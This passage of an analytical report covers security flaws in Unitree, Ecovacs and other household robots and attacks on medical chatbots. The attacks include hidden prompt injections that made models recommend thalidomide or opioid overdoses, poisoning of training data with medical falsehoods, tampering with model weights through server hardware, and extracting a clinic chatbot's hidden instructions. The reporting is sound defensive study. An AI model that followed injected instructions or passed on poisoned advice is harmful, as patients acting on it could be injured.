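AHA! chose the lower figure because the four CVE entries divide the attack into parts, and the weak login has its own entry, CVE-2025-60250. Each entry describes a fault that Unitree could repair separately. But this division makes the whole attack look milder than it is. BeyondMachines lists a score of only 5.0 for the login flaw, although a sound login would have kept strangers out and blocked this route to root access. It lists 4.7 for the fixed word, which has a third entry, and 8.2 for the remaining entry, CVE-2025-60017, which describes much the same mistake as CVE-2025-35027 in a neighbouring piece of software. A reader who looked up only one of the four could conclude that the attack was of only Medium or High severity.

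The score could not have been much higher. Under version 3.1, a flaw can score at most 8.8 if the attacker must be nearby and the attack stays within one security authority, so it cannot be rated Critical, whatever machine it is in.

None of the three totals includes any danger to people. The increase from 7.3 to 8.8 comes entirely from easier access and from the attacker's ability to stop the robot. Yet AHA!'s advisory warns that captured robots can "endanger the lives, health, and property" of their operators and bystanders.

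That warning is an inference from control of the robot, because the researchers who found the takeover method did not publish a test in which a captured robot struck a person or a dummy. The inference is reasonable for the larger machines. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), and someone with root access could disable its collision detection, according to Olivier Laflamme, who broke into the same model in 2026. A robot of that weight could break a bone or knock someone down a staircase. No one knows how often an attacker would manage to kill someone.

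### Wormable but not "automatable"

The US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment on 30 September 2025, using SSVC, the method that produces decisions instead of scores. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a copy of the official record, lists CISA's conclusions that a demonstration of the attack exists, the technical impact is total, and the attack cannot be automated. The last conclusion seems to contradict the finders, who called the flaw "wormable", and AHA!, which called it "extremely viral" when combined with the weak login.

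CISA gave no explanation, so any account of its reasoning is a guess. In SSVC, an attack is automatable if an attacker can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. One accepted reason for answering "no" is that attackers can't search for the vulnerable product over a network. An attacker can scan the internet for a faulty web server, but not for robots listening for Bluetooth messages, so somebody has to bring a transmitter close to the first robot.

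After that, the answer depends on whether other robots are nearby. In a warehouse with thirty robots, the first one captured could find and attack the others without any human decision. CISA's "no" fits the start of such an attack but not the later spread, which "wormable" describes. "Yes" would have been more useful to the owner of a fleet, though the difference matters little to a family with a single Go2.

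SSVC allows for this, because each organisation is supposed to answer the questions for its own circumstances. The organisation also has to add an answer about injury, which CISA's three answers don't cover. An organisation that only copied the public entry would have left out both how the takeover could spread within its own building and the risk to people working beside the robots.

GCVE's copy also includes a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. On 29 October 2026 the estimate was 2.7%, higher than for about 86% of catalogued flaws. That figure deserves little weight here because the model is trained largely on attacks detected by sensors on computer networks, which would be unlikely to detect a Bluetooth attack in a car park.

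### Unitree starts to answer

Makris had earlier found a backdoor in an older Unitree robot dog, the Go1. He told IEEE Spectrum that the company either introduced such flaws deliberately or developed its products sloppily. Pandaily reports that Unitree blamed the Go1 case on hackers who had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's cloud service, and said that later models did not use that service.

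The next researchers to report a flaw had a different experience. In October 2025 Laflamme and a colleague, Ruikai, found that someone on the same network as a Go2 could make it run their code as root without logging in. Unitree's security staff replied within a day and asked them to try the attack on newer software. It failed there, but the pair found another attack that worked, through the programs stored in the owner's phone app. By 18 November Unitree had reproduced both attacks, and the next day it opened an official channel for reports. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes the company's security team as prompt and respectful but "stretched extremely thin".

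Laflamme sent his report to Unitree through a private link, which a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted on X on 6 November. The researcher removed the post after Laflamme's team got in touch. Laflamme believes it was an honest mistake, but even an accidental leak can put owners at risk. How the link left Unitree remains unexplained.

Unitree released a fix for the phone-app route on 24 February 2026, in version 1.1.13, almost four months after the first message and two days before Laflamme published. He expects the other flaw, CVE-2026-27509, to remain in the EDU version of the Go2 because of that product's purpose. Its buyers presumably want open access to program the robot, and a password would get in their way. Omitting the password may be sensible in a locked laboratory, but it leaves the robot open to anyone who gets onto the laboratory's network.

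### Two more routes into the G1

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the plain G1. On 27 August 2026 he published two ways to gain root access. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots running software versions from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2.

An attacker on the robot's network can exploit the first, CVE-2026-76639. The G1 has an AI chatbot, and a service on the robot accepts documents for the chatbot to draw on. The service did not properly check where it stored them, so an attacker could place a file where another program would run it as root. The fault is in the software around the language model, so training the model to refuse harmful requests would not have prevented it.

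The second, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. By this time each G1 EDU had its own key instead of one shared by the whole product line. A nearby device could request an encrypted copy of the robot's key. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it, but the service did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network the attacker controlled and then use a memory error in its Bluetooth software to gain root access.

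This attack could spread too. Laflamme showed one captured G1 attacking another, which is stronger evidence than the UniPwn finders had, but he tested only two robots in one room. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, notes that this leaves the attack's real reach unclear. The test doesn't show how reliably the attack would travel through a crowded building, where robots are often switched off, out of range or running different software.

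The 2026 attack also had a weak point that UniPwn lacked, because a captured robot had to get the next robot's key from Unitree's cloud. The key UniPwn used in 2025 was inside every robot, so stopping that attack meant updating each one. In July, about two months after learning of the 2026 flaw, Unitree made the cloud service check who owned the robot. This stopped the demonstrated attack on every G1 EDU without owners having to install anything.

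Unitree also paid Laflamme a $5,000 bounty, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth route and $1,000 for the chatbot route. The published severity scores put them in the opposite order. Under CVSS 4.0, VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* gives the chatbot route 8.7, and its *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the Bluetooth route 7.7. Under version 3.1, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639* gives the chatbot route 8.8, and its *CVE-2026-76640* gives the Bluetooth route 7.5. The Bluetooth route scores lower because it is harder to carry out. Unitree's ranking makes more sense for a robot in a public place, where a passer-by can easily get within Bluetooth range but would need a way onto the local network to use the chatbot route.

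VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE numbers, scored each route as a whole and recorded that the attacker needs no login, so these entries avoid the main problem with the 2025 score. But in both vectors it recorded no effect beyond the robot, where it could have included the danger to people. If an owner added the Safety value to the chatbot route's score, its rating would rise from High to Critical, as the hospital pump's did.

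### What remained open in the robots

The cloud repair did not correct the robots' own software. A G1 EDU would still send its encrypted key to any device that requested it, and the memory error and the chatbot fault remained. Someone who had obtained a robot's key before July, or who could get into an account linked to that robot, could still use the Bluetooth route. The chatbot route did not depend on the cloud check.

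Laflamme said in August that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, but The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version contained them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Owners therefore had no confirmed firmware fix when he published a detailed account, although the easiest way in had been closed for weeks.

In a later article, *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 4 December 2026), Laflamme says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though he has not checked this himself. Owners should install that version or a newer one, but an independent test would be better evidence that it works. The article also reports that his bounties totaled $6,700, which may include a later payment.

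It is less clear whether UniPwn has been fixed. The 2026 flaws affect the G1 from version 1.4.5, the version immediately after the last one listed as vulnerable in the 2025 record, which suggests that Unitree replaced the shared key at that point. That would have closed the original route on the G1, but it does not establish whether the other three models were fixed. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026), published in May, includes a picture from the video maker Benn Jordan with a caption describing "arbitrary command execution with the Wi-Fi password". The caption gives no software version, so the robot may have been running outdated software.

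*CVE-2026-1442* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity agency INCIBE, warns that an outsider can obtain the material that protects Unitree's update files and alter a file that a robot will still accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model on sale in February 2026. At that time nobody had publicly shown a way to get an altered file into the update process, so owners were still much safer installing official updates than avoiding them.

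Mayoral-Vilches points out that Unitree attracts this attention partly because researchers can afford its robots. Other makers' robots may be no more secure. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a database of published robot flaws, launched in December 2026 by a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may also have been fixed, but without confirmation the robots' owners can't tell.

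## Household and wearable robots: makers that declined or played down reports

Unitree eventually began to answer people who reported flaws in its robots. Hypershell, which makes a powered exoskeleton, told researchers in 2026 that it was not accepting such reports. In May 2024, strangers took over robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company Ecovacs in at least three American homes. That August, Ecovacs told customers not to worry excessively about flaws that let an intruder look through a robot's camera. The accounts of those attacks mention no injuries. The argument that such flaws could endanger life rests on what an intruder could do with a heavier or sharper machine that had similar flaws.

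### Three consumer robots and an AI agent

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) examined three robots: the Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower; the Hypershell X, an exoskeleton with two motors that help the wearer walk; and the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner held to the glass by suction. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics. The others include Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive, and Laflamme and Ruikai, who had found flaws in the Unitree Go2.

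The team used CAI, an AI agent that Alias Robotics built for security testing. CAI received each robot's name and access to the machine, but no manuals or earlier research. It looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and wrote attacks where it could. A human operator guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a maker's servers. Nearly everything CAI found was an ordinary software fault, such as a missing password check.

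The paper puts CAI's total time at about seven hours and estimates that experts would have needed 33, which doesn't support its statement that such findings would once have taken months of specialist research. The gap is smaller still in the only actual comparison with people that it reports, in which an outside team examined the exoskeleton by hand in about five hours and got similar results. That second examination is more valuable as a check on the findings than as a comparison of speed, because it reduces the likelihood that the AI agent imagined them.

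| Robot | Findings | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Exoskeleton | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Window cleaner | 17 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 38 | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

The authors assigned these ratings themselves under CVSS 3.1, and no outside body scored the findings. They also have commercial interests, since Alias Robotics markets a protection system for robots, which the paper recommends developing further, and IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) ends by offering the company's security assessments. These are reasons to look closely at the total, though they don't make the findings false.

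The 38 include two complaints about privacy law, which have no score but count as High. Another High finding is that the lawnmower has a mobile-phone modem its owner cannot switch off. Some scores also break the rules of CVSS. The exoskeleton's lack of a Bluetooth login has a score of 9.8, but a flaw that can be exploited only from within radio range can score at most 9.6 in version 3.1, even if the attack extends beyond the robot's own security authority. Two other exoskeleton findings have scores of 9.5 and 9.7, which no combination of base values can produce. These scoring errors are small, and the faults themselves may well be serious, but an outside assessor would probably have caught the errors.

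The team did not use RVSS, the robot scoring system that includes safety, although researchers from both companies had worked on it.

### What the team made the robots do

| Robot | Demonstrated | Inferred or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower | Root access to the robot; entry to the maker's message server; the ability to send commands to any connected mower | Injury from a mower under an attacker's control |
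| Exoskeleton | Bluetooth connection without pairing; access to owners' data and the maker's support mailbox | Reversal of the motors; harm to a wearer |
| Window cleaner | Sixteen commands, including motor control, movement and water spray | A fall after an attacker switches off the suction |

The lawnmower has the widest exposure. Hookii had put the same server login into every mower, so the team could reach the others through one robot, and the server listed 267 mowers. An attacker could therefore send commands from another country, whereas the attack on Unitree's robots had to start within Bluetooth range. However, the team describes no test in which it started a blade, drove a mower towards a dummy or tried to defeat a safety sensor. The team showed that it could remotely access a machine with blades, but how dangerous that is depends on protections it did not examine.

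The exoskeleton looks the most alarming because a person is strapped into it. The team took apart the phone app and counted 177 commands that the device can receive over Bluetooth, some of which control the motors. The paper lists all of them as open to anyone who connects, but it describes no trial in which an outsider's command moved a motor, with or without a wearer.

The worst outcome the authors suggest is a motor pushing the wrong way, which they inferred only from reading the app's code. One function turns the numbers from −128 to −1 into numbers from 128 to 255. The authors think this could invert a motor setting, but they say they never confirmed it. Programmers often convert negative numbers this way to fit them into a single byte for transmission, which does no harm if the receiving device converts them back. Because the paper doesn't establish whether the exoskeleton's motor controller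 does this, the fault should not count as a demonstrated danger.

The test of the window-cleaning robot came closer to demonstrating the inferred danger. The robot obeyed commands from a stranger's device, including motor commands. The paper concludes that someone could switch off the suction while the robot was on a window, but it doesn't report making the robot fall. A robot falling from a tenth-floor window could kill a pedestrian unless a safety line held it.

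The attacker might be up to 70 metres away, according to the data sheet for the window cleaner's Bluetooth module. IOActive gives the same range for the exoskeleton, though the paper gives none. IOActive also says the exoskeleton's motor functions can be run without a login, but doesn't mention that the list of commands came from the app's code.

### Hypershell's refusal and the missing CVE numbers

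The researchers write that they tried to contact all three makers and reported every vulnerability before publication. They give no dates, so it is unclear how long the companies had to respond. They quote only one reply, in which Hypershell said it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports" or outside security research. They record no reply from Hookii or HOBOT, and no fix by any of the three companies.

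Declining the report protected neither Hypershell's support mailbox nor its customers. The team had used a leftover password to open the mailbox and download the 20 newest messages, which might make a company wary, but nothing indicates that this was Hypershell's reason. The authors say they are withholding the details of their attacks until patches exist, but the paper prints a default administrator login and the format of one robot's commands, which is more than CERT/CC advises finders to publish about an unrepaired product.

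Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then chose not to apply for CVE numbers, although they believe most of the 38 flaws would qualify. One reason is the strain on the CVE system, which they expect AI-assisted discovery to make worse. They also argue that the system was not designed to coordinate repairs to a robot, which can have flaws in its radio, its update process and its maker's cloud service at once, each needing a different fix. Finally, they argue that a CVE number mainly earns researchers credit from their peers and does little to get a product repaired.

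The last point has some force, since a CVE number would not have made Hypershell read the report, and four CVE entries did not produce a prompt fix for the Unitree robots. But CVE entries also help the people who own the product. Suppose a rehabilitation clinic lends exoskeletons to patients and checks its equipment against the CVE catalogue every month. Its search for Hypershell's device would not show these faults, and the clinic could easily conclude that the device has no known faults. If staff came across the paper, they still could not learn from its inventory which firmware versions are affected or whether a later one is safe.

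Owners of the Ecovacs GOAT G1 lawnmower are better off, because an official advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database lists the mower as affected and gives 1.36.187 as the version with the fix.

The backlog is also a weaker reason than it sounds for not filing an entry. The paper cites a 2024 count in which 93.4% of newly submitted entries in the US National Vulnerability Database were waiting for analysis. Those entries had not yet received the database's own scores and product lists, but people could still find them. An entry would also have given others a place to add their own assessment, as CISA did on the Unitree record. Laflamme, one of the paper's authors, has since taken part in work on the Unitree G1 whose findings have CVE numbers.

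### How makers responded to IOActive in 2017

IOActive argues that makers treat researchers no better than they did nine years earlier, when Apa and Cesar Cerrudo examined robots from six companies and found nearly 50 security problems. The most dangerous machines in that study were industrial arms from Universal Robots, built to work beside people without a cage. Engadget (2017) reports that the researchers overrode the arms' safety features, and that IOActive considered the arms' force, even at low speed, "more than sufficient to cause a skull fracture". Although IOActive only inferred the risk of a fracture, the researchers did disable the safety features, which makes this better evidence of physical danger than anything in the 2026 study.

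IOActive contacted the makers in January 2017, published a general report within a couple of months and released technical details on 22 August, according to Fortune (2017). The makers' replies varied.

| Maker | Position by August 2017 |
|---|---|
| Rethink Robotics | Said it had fixed all but two problems, which affected its education and research robots |
| SoftBank Robotics | Had told IOActive it planned patches, but had released none |
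| UBTech | Said it had dealt with the concerns, except where a fix would limit outside developers |
| Asratec | Said the problems seemed to concern sample programs for hobbyists |
| Universal Robots and Robotis | Had fixed nothing, as far as Apa could tell from their updates |

Firstpost reported most of these positions, and Computer Weekly's *Industrial robots a security risk, warns IOActive* reported UBTech's. Apa could not test Rethink's repairs because his team no longer had access to the robot, but IOActive (2017) wrote that Rethink appeared to have patched the major problems in February, about a month after the warning.

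IOActive left that out of its 2026 summary. It wrote that four of the six makers responded, that two promised fixes and never delivered them, and that one vulnerability was patched more than a year later. The 2017 record was poor, but one company seems to have acted quickly. The known record for the three 2026 robots is worse, with one refusal and no repairs, but three companies are too few to show a trend.

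Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see a pattern of East Asian makers ignoring or declining reports from abroad. The 2017 replies fit this only loosely. Rethink, an American company, is consistent with the pattern, but Apa also found no fixes from Universal Robots, which is Danish. Unitree has since opened a reporting channel and paid a bounty, and Ecovacs now publishes security advisories that credit those who reported the flaws.

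### Ecovacs: the warning and the attacks

Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke began studying Ecovacs robots in 2018. In December 2023, they disclosed flaws in them in a talk called *Sucking dust and cutting grass* at a hacker conference in Germany.

The company protected the Bluetooth messages of many different products with the same secret key. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* (2025) explains that an attacker within range could control any robot that used the key, and lists the GOAT G1 lawnmower among the affected products. The other flaw was that the owner's app checked the four-digit PIN for the live camera but the company's server did not, so someone logged in to the account could get around it.

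Giese told Ecovacs about the Bluetooth problem that December, and he says the company did not answer at first. Five months later, strangers took over at least three Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners within a week. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, which draws on reporting by ABC News in Australia, places the robots in Minnesota, Texas and California. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard broken-up sounds from his robot and opened the app. Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* reports that he saw someone else was using the robot's camera and remote control. He changed his password, but the robot restarted and shouted racist abuse until he switched it off. The total number of attacks is unknown.

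In August 2024 Giese and Luedtke described their findings again at the hacker conference Def Con. Ecovacs replied that the problems were "extremely rare in typical user environments" and required special tools and physical access to the robot, and that users need not worry excessively. PC Gamer reports that the company at first said it would not fix them. Paganini (2024) reports in *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* that it had changed its mind by 24 August.

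The claim about physical access was wrong for at least one of the flaws. With the owner's permission, the ABC reporter Julian Fell stood outside his office building and used a phone to send the robot a Bluetooth message that Giese had prepared. Fell and Giese could then watch through the robot's camera and speak through its loudspeaker, and the robot gave no sign that anyone else was in control. TechRadar's *If you think your robot vacuum is watching you* quotes Giese as saying that an attacker in range doesn't need to know where the robot is. He also said that Ecovacs had paid for a security certification that should have caught some of the problems.

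### How the intruders probably got in

Ecovacs told Swenson that someone had obtained his password from a breach of another website and tried it on his Ecovacs account, a method known as credential stuffing. But Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* says a password alone should not have given access to the camera and remote control, because a PIN protected them.

Together, the company's explanation and the researchers' warning explain the incident better than either does alone. The intruder could have used a reused password to get into the account, then the PIN flaw to open the camera. The Bluetooth attack is unlikely, because someone would have had to go near homes in three distant states within a few days. It is unclear why changing the password did not stop the abuse. The old login may have stayed valid, or the intruder may have had another way in. The published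 accounts include no technical investigation of Swenson's robot, and they do not show that the attackers learned anything from the December talk.

If this reconstruction is right, the severity scores were misleading. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-52325* (2025) scores a Bluetooth flaw, which let an attacker run commands on the robot, at 9.6 (Critical) under CVSS version 3 and 5.8 (Medium) under version 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-52327* (2025) scores the PIN flaw at 6.5 and 6.0, both Medium, although attackers could use it from anywhere and it is the flaw that best fits what happened in people's homes.

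The shared Bluetooth key also shows how much a severity score depends on who assigns it. CISA gave it 6.3 under version 3.1, recording only low losses, though the same record says an attacker could control the robot. The 2026 study gave the exoskeleton 9.8 for a similar lack of protection over Bluetooth.

### The repairs came a year later

| Date | Ecovacs repair |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | New firmware for the Bluetooth takeover |
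| 17 December 2024 | Corrected PIN check, in the app and on the server |
| By 10 July 2025 | Updates for further flaws in vacuum cleaners and their base stations |
| 15 November 2025 | New firmware for a weak root password on the X2 OMNI |
| 5 December 2025 | Server update for weak permission checks |

The first two dates come from Ecovacs' *Bluetooth Remote Code Execution (BLE RCE) Vulnerability in Deebot Product Series* (2024) and *Insufficient PIN Validation for Live Video Feed Access in App* (2024). Ecovacs released the Bluetooth fix almost 11 months after the public talk and the PIN fix seven months after the attacks in May. The CVE record for the shared key still lists every version as affected and doesn't list a corrected one.

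Ecovacs later did better. CISA first published *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* in May 2025, and within eight weeks updates were available for every affected device. CISA knew of no attacks that used those flaws. The last repair in the table fixed weak checks that, as Ecovacs acknowledges in its *Product Server-Side Security Update Notification* (2025), could have exposed camera footage and given someone control of a device.

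Ecovacs' notice *Serial Port and Password Security Vulnerabilities in Deebot X2 OMNI Devices* (2025) gives only CVE-2024-11147 as the source of the report, and names no researcher. That may be careless paperwork, but it suggests that the company was working from the public CVE catalogue when it repaired the flaw, a use of the catalogue that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues doubt.

### From a vacuum cleaner to a lawnmower

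The people in Minnesota, Texas and California suffered abuse and an invasion of privacy, and one intruder chased a family's pet with the robot. A robot vacuum is too light and slow to do much worse in most homes. The attacks, apparently carried out for amusement, weaken the common reassurance that nobody would bother to hijack a household robot. They are not evidence that such intruders want to injure anyone, and most people who would shout at a family through a robot's loudspeaker would probably stop short of that.

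The same flaws are more worrying in a lawnmower. The shared key, the Bluetooth command flaw and the PIN flaw all affected Ecovacs mowers as well as vacuum cleaners, but the published attacks involved only vacuum cleaners, and the vulnerability records describe no test with turning blades. The danger an intruder could pose to a child on the lawn depends largely on how the maker built the emergency stop. An intruder with root access may be able to keep the blades turning if the software decides when to stop them, but not if lifting or tilting the mower cuts their power through a separate circuit. Neither the Ecovacs advisories nor the study of the Hookii mower covers this point.

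## Medical AI: altered advice and the regulator's test of patient harm

A medical chatbot can injure someone only if a patient or doctor acts on what it says. Researchers have altered the medical advice of language models by slipping instructions into the conversation, planting false text in the training data, and tampering with the computer that runs the model. These methods require very different kinds of access, and none of the demonstrations involved a real patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a security flaw in a medical device by how easily someone could exploit it and how seriously a patient could be hurt, but many medical chatbots fall outside its rules.

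### Instructions hidden in the conversation

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested whether prompt injection could make general-purpose models recommend harmful treatments. They wrote twelve conversations in which a simulated patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment and later asks whether the advice is safe. Their software added hidden instructions to the request for treatment. Some used the patient's details to make a bad recommendation sound like ordinary medical reasoning, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. They counted the attack as successful if the model's next reply recommended the unsafe treatment.

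The team ran each conversation on three small, cheap models, three times with the hidden instructions and three times without.

| Model | Unsafe recommendation | Still unsafe at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (Google) | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 | 75 of 108 |

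Without the attack, the models gave an unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations, so the hidden instructions caused nearly all of the failures. The attack's effect on follow-up replies is less clear, because in the conversations about opioid painkillers, 18 of 36 follow-up replies were still unsafe after an attack, but so were 10 of 36 without one.

The overall success rate of 94.4% combines conversations with very different levels of danger. Five of the twelve concerned only red ginseng, a herbal remedy. Others concerned thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman, or a painkiller that can be fatal when combined with the patient's antidepressant. The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% for the most dangerous group, but that figure seems to belong to the group below it. The paper's list puts five conversations in the most dangerous group, which makes 45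 trials, and the result for 45 trials is 93.3%. The correction is small and doesn't affect the conclusion.

In October 2025 the team tested the thalidomide conversation on three leading models of the time. Code simulating a malicious program in the patient's browser changed the first message before it reached the model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five, while none did without the attack. The experiment shows that stronger models were vulnerable, but it was too small to establish how often the attack would work, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

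Lee and colleagues write that prompt injection needs no privileged access, but the attacker in this experiment needed code running in the patient's browser, such as a malicious extension. Someone with that access could replace the model's answer on the screen, and improving the model would not prevent this. The model's weakness matters more when a chatbot reads text written by an outsider, such as a web page or a document in a patient's file. The team discusses this danger but did not test it.

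### False text in the training data

An attacker who cannot reach the conversation could try to corrupt what the model learns. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 case study on breast cancer, explains that developers train language models largely on public text and clinical researchers then reuse the models for tasks such as summarising patients' notes. False text in one public collection could therefore affect many medical tools.

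In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues measured how little false text it takes to corrupt a medical language model. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a large public text collection that developers use to train language models, with computer-generated articles containing medical falsehoods. They then compared models trained on the altered text with models trained on the original.

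Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words and fragments of words) made harmful output slightly more likely. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that is one million tokens, or about 2,000 short articles. The corrupted models did as well as the uncorrupted ones on the standard tests of medical language models, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

The attacker only needs to publish text where the developer will later collect it, and needs no access to the developer's computers. But the team altered its own copy of the data and planted nothing on the web, so the study doesn't show how much false text would survive a developer's filters. The models were also much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, which usually go through further training that might weaken the effect. And the attacker could not choose when the bad advice appeared or which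 patients received it.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check flags statements that have no match in the database. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. The check could also flag a sound new treatment that isn't in the database yet, and it might miss harmful advice that may contain no false medical fact, such as telling someone with chest pain to rest at home.

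An attacker could also interfere later, when a company gives a finished model extra training for medical work. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) examines this method. Like the backdoor that Binghamton University researchers planted in robot planners, the attack requires influence over the company's training process or one of its suppliers.

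### Tampering with the server

In October 2026, Eclypsium, a hardware security company in Portland, Oregon, demonstrated an attack that changes neither the conversation nor the training data. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, a model told a user asking about chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital, and in another test a model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

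The attack targets the model's weights, the learned numbers the model uses to calculate every answer. While the model is running, its weights are in the server's memory. Data-centre servers also contain smaller computers that help run them, including the data processing unit (DPU), which takes over some of the work of running the data centre, and the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets staff manage the server remotely. An attacker with access to the DPU can read and change the server's memory, including the weights and the code that uses them. Eclypsium says that this takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing.

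The attack generally depends on three conditions:

- The attacker must be on a network that gives access to the DPU or the BMC.
- Someone must have left certain security settings disabled.
- The attacker needs some technical knowledge, although AI agents can supply much of it.

A dishonest data-centre employee or an intruder already inside the data centre's network might meet the first condition, but a stranger with a web browser doesn't. Eclypsium says that states such as China, Russia and the United States could use the method against a chosen person. In principle, it could also affect everyone whose questions go to the altered server, without the attacker touching their devices.

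CNN's account doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts, so it is unclear whether the altered model gave bad advice about chest pain in general or only in reply to one wording, and whether its other answers became noticeably worse. Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and judged them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks that use direct access to memory.

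### What was new in the Eclypsium warning

NVIDIA, whose computing platform Eclypsium used, told CNN that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium had carried out the attack, so "hypothetical" seems inaccurate, but the rest of the reply is well supported.

NVIDIA's security team had earlier found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC software commonly used in data centres. Eclypsium had also warned, in *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware*, that a backdoor in the BMC of an NVIDIA server could control the models on it and their results. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes a 2025 attack on the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor, in which changing one bit of one weight could greatly reduce a model's accuracy.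 In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) had planted chosen medical falsehoods in a model by changing about 1.1% of its weights.

Eclypsium reports reaching a running model through the server's supporting hardware and changing its answer on a chosen subject, which is a new combination. The earlier Toronto attack made a model less accurate in general, and Han and colleagues edited a model to which they had full access. Eclypsium's result is a modest advance to a hardware engineer, but it matters more to a hospital that tests an AI service before adopting it, because the test would not reveal a change that someone later made in the server's memory.

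NVIDIA and Eclypsium largely agree about the defence. Eclypsium accepts that protections exist, but says their effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used". Neither company says how many data centres leave the relevant settings disabled, and without that number nobody can tell how exposed medical services are. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Eclypsium sells a product that checks AI hardware and NVIDIA makes the hardware.

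CNN also reports that a security platform NVIDIA announced in September guards against hardware attacks. The Associated Press's *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes it mainly as a way to limit and monitor what AI agents do. Those controls would not necessarily reveal that someone had altered the weights of a chatbot that only answers questions.

### A test of a medical service in use

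The experiments above used models in test conditions, but in January 2026 Mindgard, a London company that sells AI security testing, examined a chatbot that patients were already using. Its maker, Doctronic, runs an online clinic across the United States. Utah had just begun a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce describes the pilot as the country's first state-approved programme to give an AI system a legal part in decisions about renewals.

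Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that testers got Doctronic's public chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and then to accept fake official notices as new medical guidance. The chatbot then repeated false claims about vaccines, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment, and tripled the usual starting dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller.

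The greatest danger probably lies in the summary that Doctronic prepares for a human doctor before a video appointment. The tripled dose appeared in this summary as the system's own recommendation, so it would not have looked to the doctor like a patient's demand for more opioids. The testers did not request a prescription or interfere with any real consultation, so it is unknown whether a doctor would have noticed the error.

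The attack required only an ordinary account, but it affected only the attacker's own conversations. An attacker could use it to mislead their own doctor or to leave a corrupted conversation for another person in the household, but could not change the advice that strangers received. In this respect, the attack was much less dangerous than an altered server.

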